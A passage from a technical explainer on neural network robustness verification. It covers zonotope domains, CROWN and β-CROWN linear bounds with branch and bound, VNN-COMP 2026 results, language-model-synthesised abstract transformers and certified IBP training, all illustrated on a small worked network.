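The remaining gap of 0.083 comes from the ReLUs, since the affine layers are exact. At the input (0.6, −0.6), a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1.2, so the network computes h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1.2, which gives a margin of exactly 0.3. But the upper line of the second ReLU passes through 1.283 at a₂ = 1.2, so the zonotope also contains a point that the network never produces, with h₂ = 1.283 and a margin of 0.217.

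For ε up to 0.5, both ReLUs are stable and the zonotope gives the exact minimum, 1.5 − 2ε. Above 0.5, its lower bound is 1 − 2ε + 1/(4ε), which stays positive until ε reaches about 0.683. The IBP bound reaches zero at 0.375, and the true minimum reaches zero at 0.75.

Zonotopes give looser bounds than boxes for some quantities. For h₁, the zonotope gives [−0.183, 2.2], while IBP gives [0, 2.2]. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, but the zonotope's interval includes negative values because the lower line passes below zero wherever a is negative. PyRAT therefore runs the box analysis alongside the zonotope by default and uses the intersection of the two, which adds little overhead.

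### What the extra precision costs

A zonotope has one column of G for each error term. Passing it through an affine layer takes about as much computation as running the layer once for the centre and once for each column, while IBP takes about two runs. An MNIST image starts with 784 error terms, one per pixel, and a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072. Each unstable ReLU adds one more. If a layer of 10,000 units follows 10,000 unstable ReLUs, its G has more than 100 million entries.

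PyRAT limits this growth by merging error terms when their number exceeds a preset maximum. Merging encloses the combined effect of several terms in a simpler set, so the bounds remain sound but become looser.

**Hybrid zonotopes** avoid the growth altogether. Each coordinate has a private error term t_i with radius r_i in addition to the shared terms:

v_i = c_i + Σ_j G_ij e_j + r_i t_i.

An affine layer transforms c and G as in a zonotope and multiplies r by |W|, as in a box. An unstable ReLU multiplies r_i by s and adds d/2 to it, so it adds no column to G. If all the uncertainty is in r, affine layers work exactly as in IBP, but the ReLU rule is looser, turning [l, u] into [sl, u] where IBP gives [0, u]. If all the uncertainty is in G and every unstable ReLU adds a column, the method is the ordinary zonotope. Mirman and colleagues used hybrid zonotopes in DiffAI because training has to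 repeat the analysis many times. On the worked network, the hybrid gives the same bound of 0.217 with two shared terms instead of four. In a deeper network, it would lose precision at the next affine layer, because from then on it would treat the ReLU errors of different units as unrelated.

Lemesle and colleagues use "hybrid zonotope" in a second sense, for a shape with additional error terms that can only be −1 or 1. With k such terms, the shape is a union of up to 2^k pieces, so it can represent a ReLU network exactly. But computing a bound then requires solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only discrete values, and so far this works only for small networks.

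**Constrained zonotopes** keep the ordinary error terms and add inequalities. For each unstable ReLU, PyRAT can require the output to be at least 0 and at least its input a, which cuts off the part of the band below the graph. A bound is then no longer a simple sum of absolute values. PyRAT attaches a non-negative weight to each inequality, and any choice of weights gives a valid bound, so it can improve the weights by gradient ascent and stop at any time. The inequalities do not improve the bound of 0.217 on the worked network. The point that gives this bound has h₁ = a₁ = 0 and an h₂ that is too large, so it satisfies all of these lower limits.

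**Powersets** store several shapes and represent their union, so the analysis can keep the active and inactive cases of a ReLU separate. The number of shapes could double at each unstable ReLU, so Gehr and colleagues set a maximum N. When the number exceeds N, their program repeatedly replaces two shapes whose bounding boxes have nearby centres with one shape that contains both.

**General polyhedra** can be defined by any set of linear inequalities. They are exact on affine layers and can describe relations that no zonotope can, since a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre. But the number of inequalities or corners can grow exponentially.

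| Domain | Cost of an affine layer | Precision | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | about two runs of the layer | loses all relations between units | none |
| Hybrid zonotope | about two runs plus one per shared term | keeps relations due to the input, loses those due to ReLU errors | none |
| Zonotope | one run plus one per error term | exact on affine layers, loses precision at unstable ReLUs | one term per unstable ReLU |
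| Powerset of up to N zonotopes | up to N times the cost of a zonotope | can keep ReLU cases apart | capped at N shapes |
| General polyhedra | often prohibitive | exact on affine layers, with no symmetry required | exponential in the worst case |

### From AI2 to current tools

AI2, the 2018 analyser by Gehr and colleagues, could use any of several domains. It processed units one at a time, without the slope rule. For each unit, it cut the shape into a part where the input is at least 0 and a part where it is negative, set the coordinate to 0 in the negative part, and enclosed both results in one shape. This works for any domain that can cut and join shapes, but with zonotopes both operations add spurious points and must be repeated for every unit. DeepZ's rule, from the same year, does not require cutting or joining.

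The evaluation covered 20 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, including a convolutional network with 53,000 units. Every pixel brighter than 1 − δ could independently take any value up to full brightness while the other pixels stayed fixed, so the perturbation set was not the usual ball. The team tested ten images from each dataset at six values of δ between 0.001 and 0.085, giving 60 properties per dataset.

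| Fully connected network with nine layers of 200 units | Proved with boxes | Proved with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

On the MNIST network, boxes proved no properties for δ above 0.005. Powersets of up to 64 zonotopes raised the total from 43 to 45. Zonotopes averaged less than ten seconds per property on the fully connected MNIST networks, while general polyhedra took several days even on the smallest ones. The complete verifier of Katz and colleagues proved none of the 60 properties on the nine-layer network within an hour each, though it refuted some. Zonotopes had a smaller advantage on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where boxes proved just as many properties at the two largest values of δ.

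Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare defences that came without certificates. They chose 20 images and, for each, considered the line from the image in the direction of a one-step attack. A line is a zonotope with a single error term, so the analysis starts with very little uncertainty. AI2 could prove robustness over an average distance of 0.026 for an undefended network and 0.209 for one trained adversarially with PGD. Two other defences reached only 0.031 and 0.042. Adversarial training had made the network easier to certify along these lines, but a proof along one line does not cover the rest of the ball around the image.

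In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list several tools that still rely on zonotopes. PyRAT, which the French research organisation CEA has developed since 2019, came third in the competition. In 2026 its developers extended it to properties that involve several inputs or several networks at once. Zonotopes suit these properties because quantities from different networks can share error terms. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, came sixth. It processes many zonotopes at once on a graphics card, repeatedly narrows down the part of the input set that could still be unsafe, and can also analyse a network that controls a moving system such as a car. The winning tool uses linear bounds instead of zonotopes.

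### Transformers written by language models

Every new activation function needs its own abstract transformer, and an error in a transformer undermines every certificate that depends on it. Experts have usually derived these transformers by hand. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses a language model to write them and a separate program to check them.

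The user names an activation function and a domain. The model receives the grammar of a small language for writing transformers, two worked examples, and any feedback from earlier rounds. It proposes several candidates, which then go through these steps:

1. A checker looks for errors such as unmatched brackets and undefined names, and sends faulty code to a second model for repair.
2. A program based on Z3, an automatic theorem prover, tries to prove the soundness condition for all abstract elements. If the candidate is unsound, it returns a counterexample.
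3. A cost function measures how far the true outputs fall outside the candidate's bounds at sampled points, with more weight where the activation is steep.
4. The unsound candidate with the lowest cost goes into the next prompt, along with its counterexamples.

The loop ends when a candidate passes the soundness check or the attempts run out.

One test used HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and x/6 + 1/2 in between. Gu and colleagues chose it because they knew of no published sound transformer for it in DeepPoly, a domain that gives each unit separate lower and upper linear bounds. For the interval [−4, 4], Llama 4 Maverick proposed the line x/8 + 1/2 as both bounds. At x = 3 the function equals 1 but the line reaches only 0.875, so the upper bound is false. Sound bounds here require two different lines, such as (x + 3)/7 below and (x + 4)/7 above. Llama and Claude Opus 4 needed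 many rounds of feedback to reach a sound rule, GPT-4o needed several, and GPT-5 succeeded without counterexamples. When the team removed the cost function from Llama's feedback, most of Llama's candidates were well-formed but unsound.

Gu and colleagues also prove that the search ends after finitely many successful steps, because each one must lower the cost function by at least a fixed amount. The theorem does not guarantee that the model will find such a step.

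To test precision, they used the rules from GPT-5 to verify MNIST networks at ε = 0.005 and CIFAR-10 networks with changes to a single pixel. For ReLU and HardTanh, the new rules certified the same share of images as the existing expert rules in every reported comparison, including those for ReLU networks analysed with zonotopes. Results varied widely for functions without earlier rules. The new rules certified 14% of images for a small ELU network and 12% to 27% for HardSwish networks. For two HardSigmoid MNIST networks with identical descriptions, the paper reports 100% in one table and 29% in another. All these percentages are out of the images the network classifies correctly, so they are not certified accuracies.

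The automatic proof also leaves out GELU, ELU and the sigmoid, which Z3 could not handle. The researchers checked those three rules by hand, and the published rule for GELU contains an error. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, but the paper treats it as a function that never decreases and takes its values at l and u as the interval bounds. On [−2, 0] this gives roughly [−0.046, 0], but GELU is about −0.17 at −0.75. The rule as printed is therefore unsound, and the shares of up to 100% reported for GELU networks do not count as certificates.

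## Linear bounds and case splitting

A zonotope encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN and DeepPoly let the two lines have different slopes and work backwards from the margin to the input. The bounds are still loose, but they take so little compute that a verifier can split a query into thousands of cases and bound each one separately. The most successful verifiers of 2026 combine these linear bounds with case splitting.

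### Two lines for each ReLU

Storing a formula for each unit as well as an interval reduces the dependency problem, as in the earlier aircraft example. But an unstable ReLU has no linear formula, so *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the ReLU's output with a new variable that has no link to the input. Both ReLUs in the worked network are unstable at ε = 0.6, so combining this method with boxes gives −0.7, the same bound as IBP.

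CROWN keeps the link. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, bound a ReLU whose input a lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u, by two lines:

αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is free. Choosing α = u/(u − l) makes the lines parallel and gives the zonotope rule. DeepPoly, an abstract domain that Gagandeep Singh and co-workers published in 2019, uses the same pair of lines.

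The verifier starts with the margin written as a linear function of the last hidden layer and replaces each ReLU with one of its lines. For a lower bound on the margin, it uses the lower line where the ReLU has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. It then writes the ReLU inputs in terms of the layer before and repeats the process until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function c·x + d that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the perturbation set. Its minimum over the ball around x is

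c·x + d − ε Σ|c_j|.

In the worked network, m = h₁ − h₂ + 1.5, so h₁ needs its lower line and h₂ its upper line. With l = −0.2 and u = 2.2, the upper line has slope 11/12, and

m ≥ αa₁ − (11/12)(a₂ + 0.2) + 1.5.

Substituting a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂ gives

m ≥ (α − 11/12)x₁ + (α + 11/12)x₂ + 1.317.

For α = 1, the right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = −0.6, where it equals 0.2. This proves robustness at ε = 0.6.

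The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first bound the input of every hidden unit. It does this by treating each unit in turn as the output and substituting backwards from there. For a network with m layers of n units, the total computation grows as m²n³, which is much more than for IBP but still polynomial. Zhang and colleagues could process a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. The method also works for smooth activations. For example, on an interval where the sigmoid curves in only one direction, one bound is a tangent and the other is the line through the two endpoints.

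Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with an earlier method that keeps the two lines parallel, measuring the average radius that each method could certify against one randomly chosen rival class. On a four-layer MNIST network, CROWN raised this radius by 21%, from 0.0082 to 0.0100, and took 2.3 times as long to compute. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it raised the radius by 26%, from 0.0013 to 0.0017, and took 1.9 times as long. The certified radii are still far below the usual test radii of 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10.

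### Choosing the slope

CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the graph of the ReLU, but it does not always give the best margin. In the worked network, the rule selects α = 1 and gives a margin of 0.2, while the zonotope gave 0.217. The rule uses only each ReLU's own bounds, but the best slope also depends on how the ReLU's error combines with the other terms in the margin.

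The worked network is small enough to write its bound as a function of the slope:

- α − 0.7 for α up to 11/12
- 0.4 − 0.2α for larger α.

At α = 0 the bound is −0.7, the same as IBP's. It rises to 0.217 at α = 11/12, then falls to 0.2 at α = 1. The best slope here happens to match the zonotope's, but in larger networks the best slope generally differs from unit to unit.

α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast and Complete*, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. It calculates how the final bound would respond to a small change in each slope, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and clips any slope that leaves [0, 1]. Starting from α = 1 with a step size of 0.4, one step takes the worked network to α = 0.92 and raises its bound from 0.2 to 0.216.

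Every set of slopes tried during the search gives a valid bound. For any slope α between 0 and 1, αa is at most a when a is positive and at most 0 when a is negative, so the line lies on or below the graph. Stopping early or settling on a poor local optimum can only loosen the bound. An attack also uses gradients, but it searches for an input with a low margin, whereas α-CROWN searches for a proof with a high lower bound.

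The main alternative is to give the inequalities for all the ReLUs to a linear programming solver, which finds the lowest margin they allow. Xu and colleagues found that gradient ascent on a graphics card could be 10 to 100 times faster than the solver. It can also give tighter bounds, because the usual linear program keeps l and u fixed for every hidden unit. These intervals depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so α-CROWN can improve them along with the final bound.

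### The limit on relaxing each ReLU separately

Better slopes can only help up to a point. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied methods that replace each ReLU with a convex set of possible input and output pairs. For an unstable ReLU with output h, the smallest such set is a triangle:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

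No method that treats the ReLUs separately can give a tighter bound than one that uses the triangle for every ReLU and the tightest intervals that triangles in earlier layers can give. Salman and colleagues showed that this limit applies to IBP, CROWN, DeepPoly, DeepZ's zonotopes and several methods that work with the dual problem.

The limit for the worked network is 0.217, although the true minimum is 0.3. As with the zonotope, the error comes from the upper line of the second ReLU. That line cannot be any lower, because it already touches the ReLU's graph at both ends. Optimising α changes only the lower line, so it cannot remove the gap of 0.083.

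The theorem leaves open whether the gap matters in practice, so Salman and colleagues computed the best bounds that separate relaxation allows for real networks. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One was an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained adversarially. At ε = 0.1, a fast method with heuristic slopes left 71% of test images misclassified or uncertified, and the best separate relaxation reduced this only to 62%. PGD caused errors on 16%, and an exact solver given up to an hour per image showed that errors were possible on at most 34%. Most of the missing certificates were therefore due to the relaxation rather than to any weakness of the network.

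The gap was much smaller for a network of the same size trained with provable bounds. The best relaxation left 17.2% of images misclassified or uncertified at the same radius, and the exact figure was 14.5%.

One way past the limit is to bound each ReLU in terms of all the inputs to its weighted sum, instead of the sum alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops inequalities of this kind. In the worked network, one of them is

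h₂ ≤ x₁ − (5/6)x₂ + 0.1.

The right-hand side is at least max(0, x₁ − x₂) at all four corners of the input square. ReLU is convex, so the inequality also holds throughout the square. Combined with h₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂, it gives m ≥ 1.4 + (11/6)x₂, which is at least 0.3, the exact answer. On a standard collection of test networks, a fast algorithm built on such inequalities outperformed the best method that uses triangles.

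Another option is to relax several ReLUs together. A joint relaxation of h₁ and h₂ could include the constraint h₂ − h₁ ≤ 1.2, which also gives a margin of at least 0.3. But large networks have far too many groups of ReLUs to treat them all this way.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the relaxation error by splitting the query into cases. Fixing the sign of a ReLU's input makes the ReLU linear, so it no longer needs a relaxation. The verifier first bounds the margin over the whole perturbation set. If the bound is not positive, it picks an unstable ReLU, creates one case for each sign of its input, and bounds the margin in both cases. It discards every case with a positive bound and splits the others again. The verifier proves the query when no cases remain and refutes it when it finds an input with a negative margin.

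Splitting on both ReLUs of the worked network at ε = 0.6 gives four cases. The third column of the table gives the minimum of each case's formula over the whole input square, and the last column gives its minimum over only the inputs that belong to that case.

| Case | Margin | Minimum over the whole square | Minimum over the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₂ + 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ < 0 | x₁ + x₂ + 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
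| a₁ < 0, a₂ ≥ 0 | −x₁ + x₂ + 1.5 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| a₁ < 0, a₂ < 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | no such inputs |

The smallest value in the last column is 0.3, so the gap has closed. The linear bounds had already proved robustness at this radius, but at ε = 0.7 the split is needed, because the best separate relaxation gives −0.043 while the case analysis gives the true minimum of 0.1. At ε = 0.8 the network is not robust. The input (1, −0.8), which falls in the case with both inputs non-negative, has a margin of −0.1.

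The bound depends on which ReLU is split. Splitting only on h₂ would have been enough, because its upper line causes the whole error. If a₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = a₂ and h₁ ≥ a₁, so m is at least 2x₂ + 1.5. If a₂ < 0, then h₂ = 0 and m is at least 1.5. Splitting only on h₁ would leave the bound for a₁ ≥ 0 at 0.217. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. A later rule, filtered smart branching, computes actual bounds for the best few candidates and picks the split with the best result.

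No splitting rule prevents exponential growth in the worst case. A query with k unstable ReLUs can require up to 2^k cases, which is more than a billion for k = 30. This is the combinatorial problem behind the hardness results for exact verification. Branch and bound is useful in practice because good bounds settle many cases before the verifier has split most of the ReLUs.

A verifier can also split the input set into smaller boxes, which narrows the ReLU intervals and tightens the linear bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this approach for networks used in control, where a graphics card bounds tens of thousands of boxes at the same time. Input splitting works well when there are few inputs, but halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would create 2^784 boxes. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split on ReLUs.

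### Using the splits in the bounds

The third row of the table shows a problem with combining CROWN and branch and bound. Both ReLUs are now linear, so there is nothing left to split, but the bound is still −0.7. Plain CROWN sets h₁ to 0 because a₁ is negative in this branch, but then minimises over the whole square, including inputs where a₁ is positive. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete for this reason. In such cases, their verifier calls a linear programming solver, which can take the sign constraints into account.

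β-CROWN builds the signs into the bound itself. In the third case a₁ is negative, so adding βa₁ to the margin, for any β ≥ 0, can only lower it:

m ≥ −a₂ + 1.5 + βa₁ = (β − 1)x₁ + (β + 1)x₂ + 1.5.

With β = 0, the minimum over the square is −0.7, as before. With β = 1, the x₁ terms cancel and the minimum is 0.3, the exact value for this case. For a split with a ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βa instead. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can safely optimise the β values along with the slopes.

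The same terms can be used to detect impossible cases. For the last row of the table, adding β(a₁ + a₂) gives a bound of 1.5 + 2βx₁, which is at least 1.5 + 0.8β. The bound grows without limit as β increases, which can only happen if no input satisfies both conditions. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proved that branch and bound with these bounds is sound and complete.

The evaluation used 100 robustness queries for a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per query. The figures for the first two verifiers come from their developers' publications, so hardware differences may account for part of the gap.

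| Verifier | How it bounds each case | Average time | Average number of cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | linear programming | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast and Complete | α-CROWN, linear programming when stuck | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR rule | β-CROWN | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, filtered smart branching | β-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The fastest version examined about 200 times as many cases as the linear programming verifier in a twentieth of the time. Computing bounds quickly for many cases therefore worked better than computing them slowly for a few. The last two rows differ only in the rule for choosing which ReLU to split, and the better rule cut the number of cases by more than half.

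A complete verifier is useful even when it runs out of time, because the lowest bound among the cases it has examined but not yet split is valid for the whole query. Further splitting tends to raise this bound. For a small convolutional MNIST network, Wang and colleagues reported certified accuracies of 15.8% with CROWN, 59.8% with PRIMA, which relaxes several ReLUs together, and 72.7% with β-CROWN and splitting. Attacks showed that the network's true robust accuracy was at most 73.2%. On a CIFAR-10 network with a different architecture, CROWN already certified 24.1% of images and the upper limit was 24.8%, so other methods could add at most 0.7 percentage points.

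### The 2026 competition

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these techniques. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the program first runs α-CROWN on the whole query and starts branch and bound only if the resulting bounds are too loose. The competition version adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that tighten the relaxation, and uses mixed-integer programming on some smaller networks.

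VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, compares such tools on shared problems. Each query has a network, a property and a time limit, and related queries are grouped into a benchmark. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 rules gave 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for an unknown result or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply a counterexample that the organisers could check by running the network. The organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, whatever the number of queries. Tools earned no extra points for speed. Teams could choose between rented machines that cost the same, some with a graphics card and some with more processor cores.

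The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the top three of the 13 tools, together with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier.

| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
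| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN had also won the previous year. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In 2026 Vibecheck, a new tool, finished within 3% of the winner's score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines zonotopes, α-CROWN-style slope optimisation, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a graphics card. Bak had years of experience with verifiers, including nnenum, an older tool that came 11th. PyRAT's third place shows that zonotopes remain competitive, although PyRAT too uses branch and bound.

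SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how far linear bounds go without splitting. It looks for a counterexample with PGD, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the query. It proved 544 properties, about 27% of α,β-CROWN's total, but found 85% as many counterexamples. An attack that takes little compute is enough to refute most of the false properties that the best tool can refute, while proofs more often need heavier methods. But the comparison overstates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and the organisers counted it on only 17 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN had a graphics card and entered all 24. Cutting planes and mixed-integer programming also contributed to α,β-CROWN's total.

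## Training a network so that its interval bounds are tight

The verifiers in the competition take a network's weights as given and use their computation on the proof. Certified training instead adjusts the weights to make IBP's bounds tight, so that a single IBP pass can then certify many images. On one MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues trained this way, 8.21% of test images were misclassified or not certified by IBP at ε = 0.3. An exact solver reduced that share only to 8.05%.

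### The certified loss

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, depends on the scores only through the margins. If m_j is the margin over rival class j,

loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)), summed over all rivals j.

A large positive margin adds almost nothing to the sum, and a negative margin adds more than 1. For each rival, IBP provides a number b_j that the margin never falls below anywhere in the perturbation set. The certified loss uses these numbers in place of the margins:

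certified loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(−b_j)).

The certified loss is an upper bound on the loss at every input x′ in the perturbation set, including adversarial examples that no attack has found. Each margin m_j at x′ is at least b_j, so exp(−m_j) is at most exp(−b_j). Summing over the rival classes and taking the logarithm preserve the inequality, so the loss at x′ is at most the certified loss.

The argument also works for other losses that meet two conditions. Adding the same constant to every score must leave the loss unchanged, and lowering any margin must raise the loss. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) state these conditions in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* and credit them to Eric Wong and Zico Kolter.

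With several rival classes, the certified loss can exceed the true worst-case loss even if every b_j is exact, because the formula combines the worst cases for all the classes as if a single image produced them. For a handwritten 4, the perturbation that brings it closest to being classified as a 9 may differ from the one that brings it closest to being classified as a 7.

The network in the worked example has only one rival class. Its margin of 1.5 at the unperturbed input gives a loss of 0.20. At ε = 0.6, the true worst-case margin of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.55, and the IBP bound of −0.7 gives a certified loss of 1.10. A certified loss below ln 2, about 0.69, certifies the input, because the sum of the terms exp(−b_j) is then below 1, so each term is below 1 and every b_j is positive.

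### One training step

Gowal and colleagues mix the certified loss with the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image, the clean loss. A weight κ between 0 and 1 sets the proportions. One step on a batch of images goes as follows:

1. Read the current radius ε and weight κ from a schedule.
2. Run the unperturbed images through the network and compute the clean loss.
3. Place a box of radius ε around each image, propagate it layer by layer with the IBP rules, and merge the last layer with the subtraction of scores to get the bounds b_j.
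4. Average κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss over the batch.
5. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to every weight and bias, and move each one a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

The last step is possible because the interval rules consist of matrix products, absolute values and maxima, whose gradients the usual software can compute.

Two training steps on a copy of the worked network show the effect, with ε = 0.6, κ = 0, a step size of 0.1 and the biases fixed. The IBP bound starts at −0.7 and depends on the lower end of h₁ and the upper end of h₂. The ReLU has clipped the lower end of h₁ to zero, so small changes to the weights leading into h₁ do not affect the bound. The first step therefore changes only the path through h₂. The weights from x₁ and x₂ into a₂ go from 1 and −1 to about 0.89 and −0.96, and the weight of h₂ in the margin goes from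 −1 to −0.85. This raises the IBP bound to −0.21. The second step raises it to 0.11, so IBP certifies the copy at a radius where it failed on the original.

The true worst-case margin has risen from 0.3 to 0.72, so the network is more robust, and the gap between the true margin and the IBP bound has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.61. With only this one training image, gradient descent could keep shrinking the weights until the network gave every input the same answer. In a real dataset, doing so would raise the loss on images of the other class.

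### Why the plain recipe fails

This procedure usually fails if it uses the full radius from the first step. Gowal and colleagues tried this on MNIST at ε = 0.4, and no model exceeded 11.35% accuracy. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 1,135 show the digit 1, so a network could reach that accuracy by labeling every image a 1.

In an untrained network with a standard initialisation, the average width of the interval boxes can grow six-fold or more at each layer. At that stage the certified loss depends mostly on the widths and hardly at all on the image's content. The easiest way to narrow a box is to push ReLU inputs below zero, because an inactive ReLU outputs the interval [0, 0]. Shi and colleagues found that IBP training leaves far more units inactive than active, and that shorter schedules make the imbalance worse. A unit that is always inactive contributes nothing to the classification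 and passes no gradient back to earlier layers.

Gowal and colleagues solved this by changing ε and κ gradually during training. Training begins with ε = 0, where the certified loss equals the clean loss, and the radius then rises linearly to its target. Over the same period, κ falls from 1 to 0.5 or 0, which shifts weight from the clean loss to the certified loss. For MNIST, they kept the radius at zero for 2,000 steps and increased it over 10,000, out of 60,000 steps in total. For CIFAR-10, the increase took 50,000 of 100,000 steps, with 1,600 images per batch and 3,200 passes through the training data in total. The final training radius can also exceed the test radius. They made it 10% larger for CIFAR-10, and their best MNIST results at ε = 0.3 came from networks trained at 0.4.

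### Shortening the schedule

Shi and colleagues reasoned that the long increase in ε mainly serves to find better starting weights, and that one could choose such weights directly. They draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, for which the average absolute weight is σ√(2/π). With n inputs per unit, setting the growth factor of the interval widths, (n/2) × (average absolute weight), to 1 gives

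σ = √(2π)/n.

For a 3 by 3 convolution over 64 channels, where the standard factor is 6, the new weights are on average six times smaller.

Smaller weights also weaken the ordinary signal. Shi and colleagues therefore add batch normalisation after every layer. For each unit, it subtracts the batch average, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. They compute both statistics from the unperturbed images and apply the same transformation to the intervals. Centring the values near zero before the learned shift leaves more units active. Earlier certified networks used batch normalisation in some layers or none.

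Two extra penalties apply while ε is rising. The first compares the average interval width at each layer with the width at the input, and takes effect when the ratio exceeds a preset tolerance. Without batch normalisation, simply shrinking all the network's values could avoid this penalty. The second compares how much the active and inactive units in each layer contribute to the mean and the variance of the interval centres, and takes effect when one group dominates. Both penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its target, leaving only the certified loss.

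In an ablation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 160 passes over the data, batch normalisation after every layer cut the share of images misclassified or uncertified from 69.4% to 67.0%. Adding the new initialisation and both penalties cut it to 65.6%. The initialisation without the penalties gave 67.6%, slightly worse than batch normalisation alone. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initialisation's smaller signal may hinder early training, which is close to ordinary training because ε is still small. The full method needed about a twentieth to a sixtieth of the computation of earlier methods with comparable results, and most later certified training builds on it.

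### Changing the loss or the bound: DiffAI and CROWN-IBP

DiffAI, by Mirman and colleagues, can train with boxes or any other domain whose transformers have gradients. According to De Palma and colleagues, its loss is the clean loss plus a constant 0.1 times a penalty on the smallest certified margin, so the penalty depends only on the most dangerous rival. The penalty uses the softplus function, ln(1 + exp(t)), a smoothed version of ReLU. IBP training as Gowal and colleagues set it up uses DiffAI's box domain, but includes every rival through cross-entropy, merges the last layer, and adds the schedule. On their smallest network, just replacing softplus with cross-entropy reduced the share of misclassified or uncertified MNIST images at ε = 0.4 from 30% to 26%.

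CROWN-IBP, introduced in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), addresses the loose bounds at the start of training. It takes the ReLU intervals from a forward IBP pass and substitutes backwards only from the margins, which avoids CROWN's slowest step, substituting backwards from every hidden unit. The backward pass then takes about as long as one ordinary forward pass for each class. Xu and colleagues later made this time independent of the number of classes.

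The training loss uses a mixture of the two bounds on each margin:

(1 − β) × IBP bound + β × CROWN-IBP bound.

Both are lower bounds on the same margin, so any mixture of them with weight β between 0 and 1 is also a lower bound, and the certified loss remains valid. In the worked network at ε = 0.6, the two bounds are −0.7 and 0.2, and β = 0.5 gives −0.25, which is below the true minimum of 0.3.

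Training usually starts with β = 1, where the tighter bound keeps the early phase stable, and lowers β to 0 as the radius grows. Zhang and colleagues found that linear bounds restrict the weights too much at large radii. They kept β = 1 throughout training only for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255.

They also noticed that a network adapts to the bound it trains on. When they trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP at ε = 0.3, verifying it with IBP left 10.7% of the test images misclassified or uncertified, while CROWN, normally the tighter method, left 65.3%. The best verifier for a network therefore depends on how it was trained, and may be one that takes little computation.

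### Bounding only part of the perturbation set: SABR

IBP training on the whole perturbation set produces networks that are easy to certify but classify ordinary images poorly. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, attribute this to the excess width of the boxes, which forces the weights to satisfy constraints that real inputs never impose. Their method, SABR, short for "small adversarial bounding regions", propagates a much smaller box placed where the loss is likely to be highest:

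1. Run a PGD attack from the image x and keep the point with the highest loss.
2. Choose a ratio λ between 0 and 1 and set the radius of the small box to λε.
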